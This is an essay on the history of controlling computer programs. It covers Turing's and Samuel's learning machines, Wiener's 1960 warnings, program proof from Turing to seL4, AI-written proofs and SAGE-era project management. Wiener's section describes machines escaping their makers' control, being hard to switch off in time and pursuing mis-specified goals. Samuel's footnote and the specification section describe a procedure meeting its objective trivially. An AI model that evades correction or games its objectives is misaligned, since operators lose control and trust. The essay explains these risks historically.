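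The teacher would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined by their effects, without assuming that the machine has feelings. A punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward makes the events that led to it more likely to recur. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

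Rewards and punishments alone are a slow way to teach. Turing reckoned that they cannot convey more units of information than the number of times the teacher uses them. At one signal per second, a teacher would need nearly 32 years to convey a billion digits. He therefore wanted the teacher to use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey instructions in a symbolic language, and then to use those instructions as a second channel.

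A child machine has to be trained to carry out its teacher's orders, whereas a working computer carries out its program because of how engineers built it. Turing wrote that learnt processes do not produce "a hundred per cent certainty of result", because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. A child machine might therefore ignore its teacher's order even if its circuits worked perfectly and it carried out every instruction in its original program.

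Turing held that a learning machine's basic rules stay fixed and that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which are valid for a time. He was answering readers who might find it paradoxical that a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He compared the basic rules to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws come and go under it. In the 1948 report he had already said that it was strictly nonsensical, but convenient, to talk of a machine changing its own instructions.

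Near the end of the article, Turing says that someone who uses a computer for ordinary calculation wants "a clear mental picture of the state of the machine at each moment". The step-by-step table for adding the numbers from 1 to 3 gives such a picture, but for longer programs people can get one only "with a struggle". The teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what happens inside it, but may still partly predict its behaviour. Turing therefore found it strange to say that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. He thought that the teacher's ignorance would be greatest late in the education of a machine that had started from a well-tried design. Experience with a design might therefore help people choose a good child machine without helping them much to understand the adult one.

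### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel had spent years building a machine that learned before he argued that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explains that programmers had to specify methods of solution in "minute and exact detail", which was slow and expensive. He hoped that computers able to learn from experience would make much of this work unnecessary. He ran his first checkers program on an IBM 701 in 1952 and in 1955 completed the first version that could learn.

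No computer can play checkers by working out every possible game. Samuel estimated that considering all of the about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per billionth of a second. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, normally at least three. It looked further when a capture was pending, but never beyond twenty moves. It spent about thirty seconds on each move.

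At the end of each line of play, the program gave the position a score:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures how far one side is ahead in something such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is a weight that sets how much that lead matters. Suppose the program is 2 ahead in mobility, with a weight of 4, and 1 behind in control of the centre, with a weight of 8. The two terms are +8 and −8, so they cancel out.

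The program then worked backwards, as if the opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score. For example, one move might lead to positions worth +20 or −7, depending on the reply, and another to positions worth +7 or +3. The first move would be worth −7 and the second +3, so the program would play the second.

Samuel tried two learning methods. In the first, which he called rote learning, the program stored positions from its games together with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If a three-move search reached a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. The program also discarded positions it seldom used. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average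 novice and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

In the second method the program adjusted the weights. It compared the score it had given the position at its previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current position. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the terms that had counted in the program's favour should have had more weight. If the later score was lower, the terms that had counted against the program should have had more. The program used sixteen terms at a time from a list of thirty-eight, and it regularly replaced terms that seemed useless. Samuel divided the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha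 lost several games, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's formula.

Samuel fixed the term for the advantage in pieces himself instead of letting the program learn it, and he described its sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and keep getting better at losing its pieces.

In a footnote Samuel gives another reason for the piece term. The learning method was meant to make the score of a position agree with a later score. A formula that counted the squares on the board would achieve perfect agreement, because the number of squares never changes, but it would not indicate who was winning. Samuel saw that the program could meet the goal of its learning procedure in this way without learning anything about checkers, and he prevented this by forcing it to keep the piece term.

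The first tests of the second method gave mixed results. Alpha won sixteen games and lost twelve, and at least twenty different terms had the largest weight at different times. An opponent's bad moves often misled the program. It also tended to credit positions that allowed spectacular moves, rather than the quieter earlier moves that deserved the credit. Turing's P-type machine has a similar weakness, because one pleasure signal confirms good and irrelevant choices alike.

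After some changes, Samuel ran another twenty-eight games, of which Alpha won eighteen, lost four and drew six. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during part of the second. The program became good at the middle game but still played weak openings, and after twenty-eight games it could not win a certain ending with two kings against one.

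According to Samuel, a computer could learn in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time" to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Wiener gave 10 to 20 hours the following year without citing a source, and Samuel's figure is the better one to use because he did the experiments. The program did not have to play at a master's level to beat Samuel, however, and fairly good amateurs who played it partway through the first series found it "tricky but beatable".

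Samuel knew that the program would play by the rules and value an advantage in pieces, because he had written both requirements himself. He could not have predicted which of the other terms would end up with the most weight. He also could not have written down everything a strong player knows, because he had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that checkers experts use.

### The perceptron

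People had at least chosen and named the terms in Samuel's formula. Samuel contrasted his approach with the "neural-net" approach, in which a network with random connections learns its behaviour through reward and punishment. He thought such networks might eventually become general-purpose learning machines but were a long way from practical use.

Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the first computer simulations of such networks in 1954, without knowing of Turing's report. Copeland writes in his edition of Turing's papers that they trained networks of up to 128 artificial neurons to recognise simple patterns, and found that destroying up to a tenth of the neurons at random did not affect performance. Frank Rosenblatt extended this work in his perceptron, which he described in reports and articles from 1957. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies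 each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training raises the weights of the active inputs when the perceptron wrongly answers "no" and lowers them when it wrongly answers "yes".

A person writes the procedure and supplies the examples, but the settings that distinguish one letter from another come from training. In a large network, a single weight may not correspond to anything a person would name. Someone inspecting Samuel's program could read off how much mobility counted, but a perceptron's weights may be much harder to interpret.

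### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew more alarming conclusions from machines like Samuel's. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People often took this assumption to mean that a machine's makers must always control it and could step in to change its policy at any time.

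Wiener allowed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task, or even generations later. He described human action as a feedback process, in which people observe what is happening and correct what they do. Operators must therefore be able to switch a machine off and also know in time that they should. He compared operators without this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. He also cited the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. Wiener wrote that if the boy had to search his master's library for the right spell, he could drown before he found it.

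Even simple machines can cause this problem if they are fast enough or if the effects of their work take long enough to appear. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Learning makes the problem worse because designers and operators understand little of the steps by which a learning machine reaches its conclusions.

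Wiener used the checkers program as evidence that machines can already escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. People who had played against such machines said the machines were original in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. Samuel's paper supports the point about originality but shows that he kept a good deal of control. He could no longer predict the program's play in detail, but he could stop it, intervene by hand to correct it, restore earlier settings and change how far ahead it looked. A bad move in checkers also does no harm outside the game, so the program is better evidence that a learning machine can surprise its maker than that it can become dangerous.

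Wiener illustrated the danger with nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. No machine could learn this from real wars, because humanity would probably not survive enough of them, so people would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but led to the country's destruction.

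In this example the goal causes the trouble, and a machine that nobody can interrupt makes it worse. Wiener wrote that people who use such a machine need to be certain that the goal they give it is what they really want and not just a "colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the problem with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as consolation money for his son's death in a factory accident.

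Wiener did not find it reassuring that a more intelligent machine might understand what its owner really meant. People want a slave to be both subservient and intelligent enough to help with their work, but according to Wiener, "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and supposed that such slaves must often have dominated their masters' actions instead of obeying their wishes.

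One weakness of the comparison is that a Greek slave had interests of his own, and nothing in the article shows that a machine would. But the argument can work without assuming that machines have interests. An owner who makes a machine check every step with him gets little benefit from its greater ability. If he follows its judgement because it is better than his, the machine in practice decides the matters he leaves to it, whether or not it has interests. He still chooses how much to leave to it, so the conflict Wiener describes is a matter of degree.

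### Where Wiener and Samuel part

Wiener's warnings mostly depend on machines obeying their programs, although his dispute with Samuel can be read as one about whether they do. The broom keeps carrying water because the boy told it to, and the factory makes bottles because its owner asked for as many as possible. Wiener could accept that a program and its data fully determine what a machine does without concluding that its makers are in control.

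Wiener held that people may understand what a machine is doing too late to prevent harm. Samuel knew that he could not predict his checkers program's moves, but he did not see this as a reason for alarm, because he thought a machine's aims could only come from people.

Wiener agreed that the aims come from people, but he worried that people would state them badly. Samuel picked checkers partly because it has a definite goal and known rules. The rules define winning exactly, so he could specify his program's aim completely and check whether the program was getting closer to it. He noted that many problems of economic importance lack such rules. The owner of a bottle factory, for instance, has no set rule for how many bottles are enough.

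## The view that a program can be proved to do what was specified

People who can state a program's aim exactly can try to prove that the program will achieve it. Such a proof covers every permitted input, so they can foresee the outcome of runs that nobody has traced. Jones (2003), in *The early search for tractable ways of reasoning about programs*, argues that people have had this idea for as long as they have written programs, and that the difficulty has been finding practical methods.

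### Assertions before 1950

In 1947 Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann published a report on planning programs, which they drew as "flow diagrams" of boxes joined by arrows. Most boxes described calculations or choices between two paths, but an "assertion box" specified no operation. It recorded a fact about the variables that would be true whenever the machine reached that point. Ferreira (2019), in *Software Specification*, quotes their explanation that variables may at such a point "satisfy certain relations with each other". In the summing program, an assertion box just before the loop's test could contain s = i(i + 1)/2. When n = 3, the machine reaches that test with i and s at 0 and 0, then 1 and 1, 2 and 3, and 3 and 6, and the equation is true each time.

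The report circulated widely and flow diagrams became a standard tool, but fewer people continued to use the assertions. In the diagrams for simulations on ENIAC in early 1948, von Neumann and his colleagues already left out much of the detail about the data.

On 24 June 1949 Turing gave a short talk called "Checking a Large Routine" at a conference in Cambridge. According to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/8*, the printed version contained several transcription errors, and F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones published a corrected one in 1984. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing starts with the sum of 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768. Someone who sees only the total, 26104, has to check the whole addition at one sitting because of the carries. With the column totals as well (34, 17, 29 and 23), the checker can do four small sums in any order and then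 combine them. Turing wanted programmers to help their checkers in the same way, by making assertions about the states the machine can reach.

His example was a routine that computes n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition. An outer loop raises a counter r towards n, and an inner loop uses a second counter, s, to turn r! into (r + 1)! by adding r! to itself r times. The checker confirms, one step at a time, that each assertion leads to the next. To show that the routine stops, Turing gave a quantity that falls at every step:

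2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k

Here k is a small number that marks the place in the diagram. When the outer loop advances, n − r falls by 1, and that outweighs any rise in the smaller terms.

Turing claimed that the routine would produce n! provided the answer was less than 2⁴⁰, and added that he had ignored this condition. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, argues that Turing probably had the Manchester Mark 1 in mind, which stored numbers in words of 40 binary digits. Since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹² and 15! is about 1.3 × 10¹², the routine would have worked only up to n = 14.

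Wiedijk thinks the audience did not properly appreciate the talk. In the discussion afterwards, Hartree objected to Turing's use of the word "induction".

### Proof instead of debugging

The American computer scientist John McCarthy argued that proof should replace debugging. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (McCarthy, 1996), the text of a 1962 address, he hoped for a science in which people could deduce the important properties of programs from basic assumptions, as they can deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws. In a 1985 note, *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, he called debugging "a mathematical disgrace" and compared it to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers. Mathematicians have good reason to distrust that method. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so it would pass the three or four agreeing trials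 that satisfied Babbage, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

In 1967 Robert Floyd, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, published a general method for proving that a program does what was specified. He attached a statement to every arrow in a flowchart and required a proof, for each command, that if the statement on the arrow leading in is true, the statement on the arrow leading out will be true. If the statement at the start is true, the statement at the end will therefore also be true, however many commands the machine executes. Leroy describes this as a rediscovery of Turing's idea after eighteen years. Floyd credited Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis, and Perlis later became one of the best-known critics of program proof.

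Two years later the British computer scientist Tony Hoare applied the method to program texts instead of diagrams. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) wrote P {Q} R to mean that if P (the precondition) is true before program Q starts, R (the postcondition) will be true when Q finishes. He gave one rule for each way of building a program. The rule for loops uses an invariant, a statement that is true every time the machine reaches the test at the top of the loop. The rule requires only a proof that a single pass preserves the invariant, because the same reasoning then covers any number of passes.

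Hoare opened his article with the strong claim that all the consequences of running a program "can, in principle, be found out from the text of the program itself". He also argued that proof made commercial sense, because testing often took more than half the time of a programming project and an error in some programs could result in a lost spacecraft or a world war.

### A proof of the summing program

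The summing program starts by setting s and i to 0. While i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and then adds i to s. The precondition is that n is a non-negative whole number, and the postcondition is that s = n(n + 1)/2. The invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 and i is at most n.

The invariant is true at the start, because both sides of the equation are 0 and n is at least 0. Now suppose it is true at the start of some pass, with i less than n. The pass raises i to i + 1 and adds that new value to s, so the new value of s is

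i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The new i is still at most n, because the old one was less than n. Each pass therefore preserves the invariant. When the loop ends, i is at least n, and by the invariant it is at most n, so i = n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

The loop must end because n − i starts at n, falls by 1 in each pass and cannot go below 0. The machine therefore makes exactly n passes. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but programmers can often prove that a particular program will.

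Hoare's rules establish "partial correctness", which means that the result is right if the program finishes. "Total correctness" also requires a proof that the program finishes, which the rules do not provide. Hoare's own example was a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, and he proved his theorem about it without any precondition. If y is 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the program runs forever, but the theorem remains true because it applies only if the program finishes.

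Software can now check such arguments. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives Turing's routine in the language of the tool Why3, with an invariant for the outer loop and n − r as the quantity that decreases. This version uses whole numbers of unlimited size, so it also leaves out the limit of 2⁴⁰.

### Dijkstra on the structure of programs

The Dutch programmer Edsger Dijkstra wanted people to write programs whose proofs would be short. In March 1968 he published a letter against the "go to" statement, an instruction that can send the machine to any other point in the program. He argued that people are much better at understanding fixed relations than at picturing a process that unfolds in time. So he wanted programmers to make the text of a program match, as closely as possible, what happens when it runs.

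Dijkstra asked what a person must know to describe how far a running program has got. For a plain list of instructions, the current place in the text is enough. For a loop, one also needs the number of passes completed. In the summing program, anyone who knows that the machine is at the test after k passes also knows that i = k and s = k(k + 1)/2. If go to statements let the machine jump into and out of the loop from anywhere, "after k passes" may no longer mean anything, and it becomes very hard to find another way to describe the machine's progress. Hoare reported the same difficulty in logic when he listed labels and jumps among the features for which he had no easy proof rules.

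Dijkstra's "structured programming" restricts a program mainly to sequences, choices and loops, each with one way in and one way out. A programmer can then prove something about each part and use only the result when reasoning about the whole. To show why this matters, Dijkstra calculated that if a program has N parts, each correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. With 1,000 parts and p = 0.99, that is about 1 in 23,000. With p = 0.9999, it is about 90%. A large program is therefore likely to be correct only if each part is almost certain to be, and Dijkstra thought testing could not provide that level of confidence. He gave the example of a machine that multiplies two 27-digit binary numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible inputs at 20 microseconds each would take more than 11,000 years.

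By 1972 Dijkstra was recommending that programmers develop the proof and the program together, choosing how to write the next part according to what the proof needed. Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, finds the same aim in a one-page report against the language Algol 68, which Dijkstra drafted in the months around the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering. Dijkstra judged the language by whether its structure would help people create reliable programs, and called it obsolete on that ground. In Haigh's account, he wanted a small elite of "mathematical engineers" to replace large numbers of badly trained programmers. Structured programming spread much further than that ambition, and most programmers who avoid go to statements today have never proved a program correct.

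### A correct proof and a wrong answer

The proof of the summing program is valid, but the program can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a computer stores s in a signed 16-bit word, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. For n = 255 the sum is 32,640, which fits, but for n = 256 the last pass adds another 256, and the correct sum, 32,896, is too large for the word. This is called overflow, and the result the program gives depends on how the machine's designers chose to handle it.

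| Treatment of overflow | Result for n = 256 |
|---|---|
| The program stops without a result | None |
| The machine keeps the largest possible value | 32,767 |
| The machine starts again from 0 | 128 |
| The machine starts again from the lowest negative value | −32,640 |

Hoare discussed the first three in 1969, for machines without negative numbers. Most processors today use the fourth.

The mistake is in the line of algebra that treats the machine's addition as ordinary addition. Adding the precondition that n is at most 255 repairs the proof for this computer. Hoare expected programmers to state such conditions, but he also thought it was usually better to prove partial correctness and have the machine warn when it ran into a limit. This approach is close to Babbage's rule that an engine should calculate rightly or not at all, but it does not help on a machine that overflows silently.

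In this case a test would have done better than the proof. A programmer who tried n = 256 would have seen a negative sum at once.

A 16-bit word also contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its guidance software failed to convert a measurement into a signed 16-bit number because the measurement was too large, and the rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. The programmers had left the conversion unprotected because the value could not get that large on the flight path of the earlier Ariane 4.

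### The dispute over program proof

People who disagree about program proof often disagree about what a program is. In *Cultures of Programming*, Petricek (2025) argues that what counts as a correct program depends on whether people see programs as mathematical entities, parts of engineered systems that include people, or media for thinking. Three well-known attacks on program proof point to different faults in a case like the summing program.

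In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, explained it to one another, used it and looked for mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of an ordinary program, which is long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". A colleague who reads half a page of algebra about the summing program may well ask what happens when n is large, but hardly anyone would still be asking such questions at line 14,000. In another version of the article, they concluded that verification was "bound to fail in its primary purpose" of greatly increasing people's confidence in a piece of software. They added that real programs keep changing,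 that even a small change can upset a proof, and that the specification of a real program is itself complicated.

McCarthy answered the complaint that proofs go unread by saying that a computer can check them. A checking program can be fairly small, and it accepts a step only if the step matches a rule, however long the proof is. Colleagues then need to read only the specification and the definitions behind it. This reply has held up well, because researchers have since checked proofs far longer than 20,000 lines by machine. But people must still read the specification, and a long specification may attract no more readers than a long proof.

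In "Limits of Correctness in Computers" (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith examined what a specification leaves out. He began with a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning system reported a missile attack after its radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. Designers always work from a model that omits most of the world. A proof can show that a program matches a description based on that model, but not that the model matches the world. For example, the proof of the summing program uses a model with numbers of any size, although the computer can represent only a limited range.

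A defender of proof can answer that the specification should include the missing facts. McCarthy accepted in *The Present State of Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1973) that some proofs need knowledge of the world outside the computer, though he thought that for most programs all the desired properties were purely mathematical. Petricek's *Miscomputation in software* (2017) presents the argument as a classroom dialogue about the year 2000, when programs that stored only two digits of the year could mistake 2000 for 1900. A bank calculates interest for −99 years instead of 1, and $8,617 disappears from an account. One pupil calls this a gap in the specification, which should have stated how the program stores dates. Another answers that proving the interest formula would not have helped, because the bank applied the right formula to the wrong number of years.

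Both pupils have a point. Once people know about a danger, they can write it into the specification and prove that the program handles it. The Ariane programmers had considered the size of the number, and their reasoning was sound for the older rocket. A list of explicit assumptions would have helped the team that reused the software only if someone had checked it. Smith's objection therefore still stands, although it applies equally to tests, since nobody tests for a danger they have not thought of.

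In 1988, the philosopher of science James Fetzer published "Program Verification: The Very Idea", which distinguished an abstract program, about which people can prove theorems, from the same program running on a physical machine, about which they can only gather evidence. Even if someone repairs the summing proof with exact rules for 16-bit arithmetic, only physical evidence can show whether a particular computer's adding circuit follows those rules. If a worn-out component makes the circuit add incorrectly, the theorem is still true but can't be used to predict the machine's output. Ten computer scientists responded with an angry letter to the journal accusing Fetzer of misrepresenting their field.

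Hoare had already given a calmer answer in his 1969 article. He wrote that once people had proved the correctness of the program, the compiler (the program that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware design, they could rely on the results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Fetzer's distinction is sound, but it applies to every use of mathematics. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge even though the steel might be faulty. Design mistakes also cause far more software failures than worn-out circuits do, and a proof can rule out many of those mistakes.

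### Reliable software without proof

Hoare came to doubt the urgency of his own research programme. In his 1996 paper "How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?", he observed that the disasters he had expected were rare, even though programs had grown enormously and hardly anyone had proved them correct. He credited careful design reviews, well-chosen tests, years of removing errors from products already in use, and over-engineering, such as programs that check their own data while they run. He thought research on proof had helped mainly indirectly, by giving programmers better concepts.

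In *Assertions*, Hoare (2003) describes assertions as formulas that are always true at their place in the program, and from which programmers on both sides of an interface can learn what they need to know about each other's work. Many programmers now use assertions for debugging, which McCarthy had wanted to abolish, by writing them into their code and having the computer evaluate them during tests.

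By then researchers could also prove larger programs correct, as two systems from the 2000s show. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a compiler for the language C. Its proof guarantees that the machine instructions it produces behave as the original program allows. In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. They found a few in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. They found none in the proved parts after six years of processor time, and no other compiler in the study did so well. However, CompCert does not correct the programs people give it, so if the summing program overflows, the compiled version will overflow too.

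The other system, seL4, is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its C code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, the specification about 4,900 lines and the proof about 200,000. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including developing tools, or about half a working day for each line of C. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144. That is strong evidence for Dijkstra's view of testing, at least for code of this kind. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some assembly code and the start-up code worked as intended. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

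### Proofs written by AI

At half a day per line, few organisations could afford a proof, and by 2025 proved software was still mostly confined to small parts where errors are very damaging, such as the cryptographic routines in the Firefox browser. AI systems are changing the cost, and they suit the task because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the system can try again.

In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model had to write a program and a proof that the program met the specification, in one of three languages.

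| Language | Specifications | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean requires the author to supply more of the steps. The tasks also differed between languages, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which people had already written the program and the model only had to complete the proof, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are better evidence of how fast AI has improved than of what it can do at the end of 2026.

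AI systems have also moved beyond exercises to practical software. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described how his colleague Kim Morrison had used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan then had an AI agent run more than 100 million randomised tests on the result. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash a part of the library that nobody had proved. Hoare had warned in 1969 that a proof of a program is only as reliable as the system that executes the program.

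### When the specification is wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because a program can meet a bad one perfectly. For example, a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both leave every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem about zlib, since they would always return the original file. The theorem is useful only because Claude's program also had to handle the real zlib format, which Morrison checked with the library's existing tests.

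The specification of the summing program has a similar gap. It requires that s = n(n + 1)/2 at the end, so a program that sets both s and n to 0 satisfies it. Whoever wrote the postcondition assumed that n would keep its starting value. Giving the starting value a separate name, such as N, and requiring s = N(N + 1)/2 fixes this. A careful reader can find such faults, and so can an AI system that searches for useless programs that satisfy the specification.

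Other faults cannot be found by reading the text. Suppose the customer wanted the sum of the numbers below n, but the programmer specified a sum that includes n. The proof then guarantees that the result is too large by n for every permitted input. A checker cannot detect this error because it only compares the program with the specification. Someone has to show the customer a result, such as 6 for n = 3, and learn that it should have been 3.

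## The view that control comes from planning and managing the work

The programmer and the customer of the summing program can agree on what it should do by looking at one result. In the 1950s the US Air Force paid for a program that was too large for any one person to understand and whose job kept changing. Its builders tried to control it by organising the work, with written plans, fixed stages, reviews and tests. If this approach succeeds, nobody has to foresee everything the program will do. Each person has to know only one part, and managers make sure the parts fit together.

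The program was part of SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence system that began in 1951 as research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. Its first site went into service in 1958. In *Systems Management Applied to Large Computer Programs in BUIC III*, Searle, Rosove and Sydow (1969) explain that the computer plotted the tracks of aircraft and calculated courses for interceptors. Operators could step in at almost any point, and Air Force staff made all the major decisions. In the late 1950s, more than half the country's programmers still had some connection with SAGE.

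### Benington's nine phases

Herbert Benington described the laboratory's method in *Production of Large Computer Programs*, a paper he presented at a symposium in June 1956. The public did not yet know about SAGE, so he referred to it only as a large control system.

His typical program had 100,000 instructions, divided into 80 subprograms that took turns on one computer. The subprograms exchanged information through shared tables containing about a thousand kinds of item. Programmers who had never met could therefore interfere with each other's work, for example by changing the meaning of an item that another programmer's subprogram read.

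The laboratory divided the work into nine phases to keep the parts consistent. Benington estimated how many person-years most phases would take and how many pages they would produce.

| Phase | What people do | Person-years | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational plan | Engineers and users agree on broad requirements | No estimate | 500 |
| Operational specifications | Define exactly how the system should respond, without saying how the program works | 30 | 2,500 |
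| Program specifications | Divide the program into subprograms and tables | 10 | 500 |
| Coding specifications | Define what each subprogram does with its inputs | 30 | 5,000 |
| Coding | Write the instructions | 10 | 3,000 |
| Parameter testing | Test each subprogram by itself | 20 | 2,000 |
| Assembly testing | Combine the subprograms and test them with simulated and then live data | 30 | 1,500 |
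| Shakedown | Test the complete program where it will be used | No estimate | No estimate |
| System evaluation | Judge how well the system performs | No estimate | No estimate |

On these figures, people would spend 70 of the 130 person-years writing specifications and only 10 writing instructions. Benington assumed $15,000 for a year of an engineer's work, another $15,000 for management and supporting programs, and 3,000 hours of computer time at $500 an hour. That comes to $5.4 million. He gave the total as about $5.5 million, or $55 an instruction, while the other speakers hoped to get the cost below a dollar an instruction.

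The plan relied on people foreseeing what each subprogram would do. Benington wrote that the coding specifications made it possible to "predict precisely the output of the subprogram" for any inputs. Ideally, coding would then be a mechanical translation. But he also reported that programmers found inconsistencies as they coded, and the laboratory had to revise the coding specifications and occasionally the operational ones.

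Individual programmers did not always know the exact instructions the computer would execute. A separate design group decided where in memory each program and table would go, sometimes long after the programmers had finished debugging, and the computer filled in these addresses when it read the program.

Nobody could foresee everything the whole program would do, either. Benington doubted that anyone could test 100,000 instructions thoroughly, because the program would never receive every possible input in its lifetime. A small change could pass a few tests and still cause serious errors elsewhere, so he wanted the team to keep every successful test and repeat them all after each change. Repeating the tests could also reveal a fault in the computer, since an unchanged program should still pass every test it had passed before.

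Benington also rejected the common sales argument that a programmed system could adapt to any change in military procedure without expensive changes to equipment. A minor change in what the system should do could require several hundred revisions to the specifications, and new manuals and tests.

### The prototype that came first

Benington's 1956 paper left out that the team had built an experimental program of 35,000 instructions before starting on the large one. He added this when a history journal reprinted the paper in 1983. The prototype performed the basic functions of air defence on MIT's Whirlwind computer, and twenty people understood it in detail. The people who wrote the plan had already seen a smaller system run, though someone who read only the 1956 paper could easily conclude that the work had started with a written plan.

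Benington thought the team's biggest mistake was to jump from 35,000 instructions to more than 100,000 on a new, more powerful machine. If he could do it again, he would move the old program across almost unchanged and let it grow, which he estimated would have halved the cost. He also called it "terribly misleading and dangerous" to believe that a team must write complete specifications before any code, and compared this to specifying a rocket engine before measuring how liquid hydrogen burns.

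The claim about halving the cost is a guess made long afterwards, but the project's history fits his argument. The first version was about a year late. The team then installed dozens of major modifications at dozens of sites, and none was more than several weeks late. This is strong evidence that planning can control a large program, but by then the planners could start from a system that people already used and understood.

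### From SAGE to Air Force rules

SAGE needed far more programmers than the country had. A division of the RAND Corporation that had developed training exercises for air-defence crews took on much of the programming and later became the System Development Corporation (SDC). Ensmenger and Aspray, in *Software as Labor Process*, report that SDC trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts between 1956 and 1961. SDC struggled to keep them, and many of its methods probably spread with the people who left.

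SDC also used staged documents outside air defence. *Management Report* (Connelly and Osajima, 1963) describes how it produced a planning system for Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that operated nuclear bombers. The program had about 300,000 instructions. At least seventy programmers had to work from thousands of pages of requirements, and people interpreted the same pages differently. SDC divided the work into five phases, each ending with a document. The documents were meant to make programmers carry out each step rigorously, let supervisors inspect unfinished work, show managers the project's progress and reduce the disruption when people left.

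In January 1963 the US Department of Defense drafted a rule for all large military projects. Before full development began, contractors would have to produce definite performance specifications and cost estimates good enough for a fixed-price contract. The remaining work was supposed to need "little or no further exploratory investigation". The department took the idea from missile projects, where it wanted to stop costs from rising.

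SDC objected, and so did MITRE, a non-profit company that advised the Air Force on designing whole systems. Nobody had ever listed all the parts of such a program before developing it or had reliable figures for what programming cost. Programmers regarded much of their work as research. SAGE was an obvious counterexample, because new weapons, equipment and tactics kept changing what the Air Force wanted. According to Searle and colleagues, constant change was the system's most distinguishing characteristic.

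By early 1964 the Air Force had nevertheless decided to manage computer programs like items of equipment, with approved descriptions and formal control over changes. Contractors now had to deliver the complete specification that people had previously just expected of programming.

### BUIC III

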